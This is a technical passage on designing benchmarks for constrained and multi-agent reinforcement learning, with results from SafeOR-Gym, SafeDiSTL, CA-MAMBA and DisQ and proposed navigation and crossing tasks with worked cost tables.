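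SafeOR-Gym contains all three situations in one suite. In inventory management, all eight methods had zero cost. In maintenance scheduling, costs ranged from 20 for the Lagrangian version of TRPO to about 11,700 for a Lagrangian version of the algorithm DDPG. In the two chemical scheduling tasks, every method's cost stayed far above the limit. The inventory task was still unsolved despite the zero costs, because a simple rule that orders a fixed amount whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949 points, while the best learned policy earned 7,599.

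Offering a task at several levels of difficulty makes it likely that at least one will separate the methods, and keeps the benchmark useful as methods improve. Yuan and colleagues cite similar advice from the control researcher J. P. How, who wanted benchmarks complex enough to reveal problems but simple enough to compare. Levels can also show whether training on easier versions first raises low scores on the hardest one. PPO-PID reached a final reward of 19 on Remedy Rush's hardest level after training on all three levels in turn, compared with 7 after the same total training on the hardest level alone. Part of the difficulty was therefore in discovering a good strategy. The same approach brought no improvement on CRAX's Goal.

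### Choosing levels without favouring a method

A designer with many adjustable settings can keep changing them until a favoured method wins. Judged on Level 1 of CRAX alone, PPO-Lag would look like one of the two best methods, with two wins, but it has none at Levels 2 and 3. A small change to the cost limit can also change the winner. On Goal at Level 3, P3O won with 56 points at a cost of 23.5, while FOCOPS earned 64 at a cost of 26.6. If the same two policies had faced a limit of 27, FOCOPS would have won.

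CRAX and SafeOR-Gym do not introduce a safety method, which removes the most obvious motive for choosing a difficulty that favours one. A researcher with a method to promote can set the difficulty using only the idle, reward-only, fixed-penalty and scripted policies, and publish the levels and limits before training the new method. Reporting results for every level and limit then prevents the researcher from showing only the favourable ones. Someone else can also choose an extra level after the method is finished.

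A designer has to discard tasks that no agent can learn, but should base that decision on how the reference policies perform, not on how the candidate methods rank.

### A specification for a navigation task

The following task, which nobody has yet tested, applies these principles. A wall with three doors divides a room in two, and the order of the doors changes every episode. A wheeled robot earns one point each time it reaches a goal on the other side of the wall, and the next goal appears on the side the robot came from. Each step on a hazard has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

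| Door | Steps per trip | Unsafe steps per trip | Points per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Narrow | 50 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Far | 200 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A robot that stays idle has zero reward and zero cost. With a cost limit of 25, the best policy spends 62.5 per cent of its time on trips through the narrow door and the rest on trips through the far one. Its cost is 0.625 × 40 = 25, and its reward is 0.625 × 20 + 0.375 × 5 ≈ 14.4.

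No fixed penalty leads reliably to that mixture. With a penalty weight w, the wide door is worth 25 − 250w, the narrow door 20 − 40w and the far door 5. The wide door is therefore best for weights below 0.024, the narrow one for weights from there up to 0.375, and the far one above that. A fixed-penalty agent that learns the task perfectly will either break the limit or earn only 5 points, unless its weight is almost exactly 0.375.

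The limit determines whether the task separates the methods. At a limit of 50, always using the narrow door is safe and earns 20 points, close to the best mixture's 20.2, so any penalty weight within a sixteenfold range would be adequate. At a limit of 10, the best mixture earns 8.75. The benchmark should include all three limits, with 50 serving as a check where fixed penalties should succeed.

The levels add one difficulty at a time:

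- **Level 1:** The robot stops at once and can sense the whole room.
- **Level 2:** The robot needs ten steps to stop, so it has to brake well before a hazard.
- **Level 3:** The robot also senses only a quarter of the room and has to search for the doors.

At each level, the designer adjusts distances and door widths until a scripted controller with a map reproduces the figures in the table of doors. The reward an agent gives up to be safe is then the same at every level, so a change in the ranking is easier to attribute to delay or limited sight. If the reward-only agent earns less than, say, 15 points at Level 3, the level is too hard to learn and needs a wider sensor range.

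With a limit of 25, the methods should fail as follows.

| Method family | Predicted result at Level 1 | Added risk at Levels 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 25 points at a cost of 250 | Less reward as the task gets harder to learn |
| Fixed penalty | 20 points at a cost of 40, or 5 at no cost | Stops moving if early accidents are frequent |
| Lagrangian | Average cost near 25, but swings between 0 and 40 during training | Longer swings, because costs respond later to a change of behaviour |
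| CPO and related methods | Steady cost somewhat above 25 | Larger overshoot as cost predictions get worse |
| Sauté | About 14 points with no episode above 25, or only 5 with a badly chosen penalty | Misjudges how much budget a trip will use |
| Shield that forbids every unsafe step | 5 points at no cost | Violations if its model leaves out the stopping distance or an unseen hazard |

Sauté earns its 14 points from 12 trips through the narrow door, which use 24 units of budget and 600 steps, and two trips through the far door. A Lagrangian agent could earn as much on average, so the violation probability has to be reported along with the mean cost. The swings may be smaller than predicted, because neural networks usually change their behaviour gradually.

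A variant of Level 1 tests two constraints. The far route crosses a restricted area for 20 steps per trip, and the robot may spend at most 30 steps there per episode, in addition to the limit of 25 on hazards. A robot can earn 14 points while meeting both limits on average, by making 12.5 narrow trips and 1.5 far ones. A method that only compares the total cost with the total limit of 55 could use the narrow door every time. Its total cost would be 40, which is within the total limit, but it would exceed the hazard limit by 15.

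## Designing tasks that separate ways of coordinating agents

A robot that stays out of a hazard zone keeps its own safety cost at zero whatever its teammates do. Under a joint constraint, however, an action's safety depends on what the other robots do at the same moment.

Suppose two robots keep meeting at a one-lane crossing. They choose at the same moment whether to go or wait. Each robot that crosses earns the team one point. If both go, they scrape past each other, which earns two points but incurs a cost of 1.

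| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | Reward 2, cost 1 | Reward 1, cost 0 |
| **A waits** | Reward 1, cost 0 | Reward 0, cost 0 |

It makes sense for A to go if it expects B to wait, and the same is true for B. If both go for this reason, they collide, and if both wait to be safe, neither crosses.

Suppose the limit allows an average cost of 0.04 per meeting. If each robot goes with probability p, independently of the other, the team earns 2p points at an expected cost of p². The highest p within the limit is 0.2, which earns 0.4 points per meeting. If A always goes and B always waits, the team earns 1 point at no cost. Both teams stay within the limit, so only the reward shows which one coordinates better.

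A fixed order of priority solves this version completely. The crossing therefore tests whether a team can settle on a rule during training, but the robots never have to react to each other.

### Shields that depend on teammates

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses almost the same example to explain a problem with shields. Suppose each robot has its own shield, which permits an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Neither shield ever permits going, so both robots wait forever. A central shield that controls both robots only has to stop them from going at the same time.

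Their solution is a contract in which each agent makes a promise, and the promises together guarantee the team's safety. If B promises to always wait, A's shield can let A go. Before training, software checks the whole set of promises against a finite model of the environment. The team then tries several contracts that passed this check and favours those that have recently earned the most reward.

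In Pressure Plate, one of the six environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. An individual shield has to allow for a teammate stepping off a plate, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If both teammates promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

In three of the six environments, including this one, no combination of independent shields could guarantee the full safety rule. Where such shields existed, contracts led to more reward than the shields did and came close to the results of a shielded central controller. The comparison covers only reward because every certified contract guarantees safety as long as the model is correct.

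One robot's safe reaction can also endanger another. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) describes three robots, the middle one about to hit an obstacle. If it brakes, it will collide with the robot on its right, so that robot has to brake too, while the one on the left can carry on. A simple shield would stop all three. MAMPS brakes only the endangered robot at first, simulates what happens next, and makes others brake as needed. A designer can test for this difference by making robots travel close together, because with wide gaps each robot can brake without regard for the others.

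### Sharing the blame for a violation

Without a shield, a team has to learn from experience whose action caused a joint violation, which is known as the credit assignment problem. The simplest approach, uniform blame, assigns every agent the same cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian does this when the cost is shared.

*SafeDiSTL* illustrates the risk with three robots moving a load past an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty for a collision, the two that were pushing usefully also learn to hold back. The team can end up deadlocked, with the load stuck in front of the obstacle.

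The SafeDiSTL method divides the blame by influence. It first writes the safety rule as a formula that measures how far the team is from breaking it, or how badly it has broken it. A cost arises only when a violation becomes worse than any earlier one in the episode. The method then charges agent i

charge = N × (increase in the worst violation) × zᵢ / Σ zⱼ,

where N is the number of agents and zᵢ measures how strongly a small change in agent i's action would have affected the violation over the whole episode. Suppose the worst violation increases by 0.06 and the three robots have influences of 6, 2 and 2. Their charges are 0.108, 0.036 and 0.036, which average 0.06. Uniform blame would charge each of them 0.06.

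The method measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot pulling the load away from the obstacle can get as much blame as one pushing it closer. The method also needs a differentiable simulator, which lets it calculate how each action changes everything that follows. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian do not use this information.

Even when every agent is blamed equally for a cost, each can in principle learn whether its own actions affect that cost. Over enough varied episodes, an agent whose actions make no difference will see the same average cost whatever it does. Noise makes this harder to learn, probably most when many agents share a cost or when training is short. Researchers using a task to test credit assignment should therefore report results at several training lengths.

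### Carrying a load

In the transport task in *SafeDiSTL*, three robots push a package to a goal past one, two or three obstacles. The package must stay at least a small distance from every obstacle throughout the episode. Each method was trained with six seeds for 15 million simulation steps, then tested from the same 500 starting positions per seed. The table also includes two versions of SafeDiSTL with uniform blame, one of which sets the weight of the safety penalty using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size.

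| Method | Reached goal, 1 obstacle | No violation, 1 obstacle | Safe success, 1 obstacle | Safe success, 3 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (ignores cost) | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 3.5% |
| Uniform blame | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Uniform blame, Adam | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% | 0.6% |

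With one obstacle, the task clearly separates SafeDiSTL from the rest. MAPPO usually reaches the goal but hits the obstacle on the way. Teams with uniform blame usually stay safe but rarely deliver the package, as one would expect if the agents were deadlocked.

An excessive penalty could also produce this pattern. Changing only how the penalty adjusts raised safe success under uniform blame from 0.2 to 5.6 per cent. Training agents with each method of sharing blame, at a range of fixed penalties, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the method.

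With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe success falls to 16.2 per cent, against 4.5 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, every method is below 4 per cent, and SafeDiSTL's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian is within the noise. Even MAPPO reaches the goal in only 18 per cent of episodes with three obstacles, so moving the package at all is much of the difficulty. The three-obstacle version therefore has a floor effect and is of little use for comparing how methods coordinate agents.

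MACPO's score of zero probably reflects poor training more than a weakness in how it handles joint constraints. An overly cautious team would rarely hit the obstacle, but MACPO's teams never reached the goal and broke the rule in 91 per cent of episodes, presumably more often than if they had never touched the package.

The comparison also gave SafeDiSTL an advantage unrelated to blame. SafeDiSTL and MAPPO train one policy network that all agents share, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train a separate network for each agent. With the same number of simulation steps, each of MACPO's three networks learned from a third as much experience as the shared networks did. To test whether tuning explains MACPO's failure to move the package, one could give MACPO a shared network, try several trust-region sizes, and run HATRPO, the reward-only algorithm it builds on. If HATRPO also fails, the constraint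 is not the cause.

### Staying connected and sharing a road

The same study has two other tasks with joint constraints. In one, four agents move through two staggered passages to a shared destination while staying close enough to communicate. They may form a chain, but no link can exceed 3.325 metres. SafeDiSTL had a safe success rate of 43.9 per cent, compared with 32.8 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4 for MACPO and 0.8 for MAPPO.

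SafeDiSTL and MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the team connected about equally often, in 55 and 57 per cent of episodes. SafeDiSTL's advantage came from reaching the destination more often. It even outperformed MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, by 72 per cent to 51. *SafeDiSTL* attributes this to agents hitting fewer obstacles when they stay together. Safety and success therefore partly coincide on this task, so it is a weaker test of how a method trades one against the other.

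The third task models road traffic. Six outer regions send vehicles to one another through a shared core, and each region's agent controls how many vehicles it lets in. Beyond a certain number of vehicles, the core becomes congested and traffic slows. Even if every agent lets in a number that seems reasonable on its own, the total can be too high.

All three constrained methods almost eliminated overloading. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as MAPPO, MACPO 48 per cent and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42 per cent. But the version of SafeDiSTL with uniform blame completed 79 per cent, with almost as little overloading in the core. So dividing blame by influence brought no benefit here, perhaps because the safe response to a full core is much the same in every region. With Adam, the uniform version failed to enforce the limit and behaved like MAPPO, so the price rule mattered more than the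 blame rule.

SafeDiSTL's developers also chose these three tasks, which all suit it because each has a shared rule expressible as a distance from a boundary and a simulator that provides the necessary derivatives. The results show that transport can expose methods that blame all agents equally. They are weaker evidence that SafeDiSTL would outperform other methods on tasks others chose.

### Costs that a passive team cannot avoid

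On many tasks, a team can reduce its cost by doing nothing. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* avoids this in its StarCraft experiments with CA-MAMBA. Each allied unit lost adds 1 to the team's shared cost, and if the battle ends with enemies still alive, the survivors normally count as lost too. On the map 8m, where eight marines fight eight others, a team that avoids combat until time runs out therefore has the highest possible cost, 8.

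The study trained CA-MAMBA on this map under several prices for cost, with three runs each.

| Price of cost | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Learned from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% |

With no penalty on cost, the team suffered heavy losses. With a penalty weight of 5, it learned to avoid combat and never won. An ordinary casualty count could have made this team look safe. The learned weight, which ended at 0.54, did nearly as well as the best fixed one. However, a weight of 1 improved both cost and win rate, because keeping units alive also helps to win. The task therefore exposes badly chosen weights but is less useful for testing how methods handle a real conflict between reducing cost and winning.

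Across 12 maps with two cost limits each, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of the 24 combinations after 100,000 interactions, and won more battles in 22. No method had met the limit of zero casualties by then, and within five million interactions only MAPPO-Lagrangian met it, on one map. Nobody has shown that winning without losses is possible on the other maps, so it would be useful to test this with a scripted player. The looser limits distinguished the methods better. CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 after 100,000 interactions, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met 5 after a million and 8 after five million.

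A second StarCraft cost counts pairs of moving allies that get too close. This is a joint cost, but a team can avoid it by standing still. After a million interactions, MACPO had won no battles on seven of the ten maps, yet its collision cost was lower than CA-MAMBA's on five maps. On one of those five, 3s_vs_3z, MACPO had no collisions and no wins, while CA-MAMBA had a cost of 0.02 and won 97 per cent of its battles.

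### When avoiding one collision causes another

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that too high a price can even increase collisions. They used Simple Spread, a task in which several agents must cover the same number of landmarks without overlapping. Their method looks at every pair of agents and scores each combination of actions as

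score = predicted reward + λ × predicted safety,

where λ is the price and predicted safety becomes more negative as more collisions are likely. The agents then exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total score over all pairs. Because the method learns the two predictions separately, λ can change after training.

With λ near zero, several agents headed for the same landmark, leaving other landmarks uncovered and colliding with each other. With λ at 5 or more, agents swerved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and caused new ones. Between these values, a team of three covered 70 to 82 per cent of the landmarks at a safety level of 93 to 99 per cent. A single cautious robot can usually stay safe by stopping, so an increase in collisions at high λ suggests a coordination problem.

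Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report that their method combined coverage and safety better than five others, including independent learners, in teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because they could try many settings on one trained model, while each competing model gave a single result. With ten agents, MAPPO sometimes matched their method's coverage, but MAPPO's results varied more.

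The researchers also shrank the agents in teams larger than four to prevent crowding, from a radius of 0.08 to about 0.05 for a team of ten. This removes roughly 60 per cent of the overlaps among randomly placed agents. Agents in the larger teams therefore had more partners to coordinate with but an easier safety constraint. To isolate the effect of team size, a designer could instead enlarge the room until randomly moving agents collide equally often per agent at every team size.

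### Attributing a failure to coordination

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as one caused by agents' incompatible choices, not by an individual agent's inability to act well. Each agent chooses the action that is best by its own estimates, but the combined actions defeat the shared goal. A low score alone can't show that coordination failed, because a team also fails when one robot can't walk. Four experiments can help tell these causes apart.

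| Experiment | Result that points to coordination | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agents independently | They fail where joint training succeeds | Independent training may be less stable or use less data |
| Remove communication | Violations rise although each agent still moves well | Agents trained with messages may lack facts they relied on |
| Change partners | Agents succeed with their own team but fail with equally skilled strangers | The new partners may be slower or weaker |
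| Replay one agent alone | Each agent succeeds alone or with a scripted partner | The task may be easier with fewer agents |

If independent learners match a method that coordinates its agents, the task doesn't require that method's kind of coordination. Including a central controller that sees everything and moves every agent helps explain failures. If the controller also fails, the task may be too hard. If it succeeds and the separate agents fail, the cause is either poor coordination or missing information, and giving every agent the full view shows which.

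Removing communication is informative only if the agents also train without it, but CA-MAMBA's agents trained with it in the velocity tasks. The CA-MAMBA study did not repeat the test on StarCraft, so it is unclear whether messages helped there.

Pairing agents from different training runs can reveal whether they depend on conventions learned with their original partners. At the crossing, robot A might learn to go and robot B to wait in one run, while in another run they learn the reverse. Both teams score perfectly. If A from the first run meets B from the second, both go and collide every time. In the opposite pairing, both wait forever. Every robot can drive, so these failures come from the conventions they learned. This test needs no new training because any experiment with several seeds already provides the partners.

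The researcher can replay one agent alone by restarting a failed episode from the same position and removing its teammates or replacing them with scripted ones. If two agents collided but each crosses safely when the other is absent, the collision was a coordination failure. Robots moving a heavy load together can't do the task alone, so they need scripted partners that push in a known way.

Open-loop agents on the original StarCraft maps showed that standard benchmarks do not always require agents to react to each other. Those agents may have learned a joint plan in training, but they acted without observing their teammates. If an open-loop team succeeds at a task, a memorised plan is enough, and pairing agents with new partners can then show whether everyone has to know the same plan.

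### Disagreement between agents' predictions

Gross and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to find coordination failures. Their method, DisQ, applies to agents that each learn to predict the total reward that will follow an action. Since all agents receive the same reward, their predictions should roughly agree. At the start of an episode, DisQ adds up the differences between them:

D = Σ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| over all pairs of agents,

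where Vᵢ is the reward agent i expects if it takes its best action. DisQ runs the episode only if D is above a threshold, normally the level that 90 per cent of 25 trial episodes stay below.

An episode counted as a failure if its reward fell within the worst 5 per cent of randomly chosen episodes. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and has to tell the other where to go. With separately trained agents, a genetic search for bad starting positions produced failures in 10.8 per cent of its episodes. Adding DisQ raised this to 22.7 per cent.

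DisQ did not always help. When three agents in Simple Spread shared one network, DisQ combined with random starting positions found fewer failures than random testing alone (3.4 against 5.0 per cent). It made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where a fighter and a healer hold off zombies. There, 63 to 85 per cent of failures occurred without the agents' predictions ever differing by more than the threshold. The agents' starting positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, compared with 7 per cent in two-agent Simple Spread, so a test that looks only at the start had little information to use.

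Knight Wizard Zombies also shows how a badly chosen failure measure can hide differences. The game ends when either agent dies or a zombie gets across the board. Every episode that Gross and colleagues recorded ended this way, so counting these endings as failures would have given every testing method the same failure rate. The same thing happened in Coin Collector, another of their games. A graded measure, such as how long the agents survive, might have shown a difference.

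Gross and colleagues acknowledge that low reward doesn't prove that agents coordinated poorly, so they checked how often agents collided in two-agent Simple Spread. Separately trained agents collided in 48 per cent of failed episodes and 22 per cent of the others. Agents that shared a network collided in 22 per cent of failed episodes and 16 per cent of the others. Collisions were more common in failed episodes, but many failures involved no collision.

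Agreement between predictions doesn't guarantee coordination either. If two robots at the crossing each expect the other to wait, both predict one point, so D is zero even though they collide. The test is also unsuitable for standard versions of MAPPO, whose agents share a single value estimate, so their predictions can't differ.

### A crossing that requires communication

A small change prevents a fixed order from solving the crossing. Before each meeting, each robot receives a load that is urgent or ordinary with equal probability, and only that robot can see which. Delivering an urgent load earns 3 points, and delivering an ordinary load earns 1. A collision still has a cost of 1. Nobody has tested this version, but the best possible results are easy to calculate.

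| Team behaviour | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always wait | 0 | 0 |
| A always goes, B always waits | 2 | 0 |
| Robots compare loads, and one goes | 2.5 | 0 |
| Each goes only if its load is urgent | 3 | 0.25 |
| Both always go | 4 | 1 |

At least one load is urgent in three meetings out of four, so robots that compare loads earn an average of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 points per meeting. Without messages, a team can earn at most 2 points at a limit of zero, so communication adds 0.5 points. If both robots sometimes went, they would sometimes go together, because neither can see the other's load.

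The value of communication depends on the limit. At a limit of 0.25, robots without messages can go whenever their load is urgent, and they earn 3 points on average. Robots that compare loads can also send one robot across when both loads are ordinary. This raises the average to 3.25, so communication adds only 0.25 points. At a limit of 1, both robots can always go, and communication adds nothing.

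Adding bystanders, extra robots on separate roads that share the collision cost but can't affect it, would make the crossing a test of credit assignment. The best behaviour at the crossing stays the same however many bystanders there are. The two methods compared should differ only in how they assign blame, with the same network and the same rule for weighting the cost. If the method with uniform blame learns well with two robots but much more slowly with eight bystanders, while the one that divides blame by influence does not slow down this much, the difference must come from how they assign blame.
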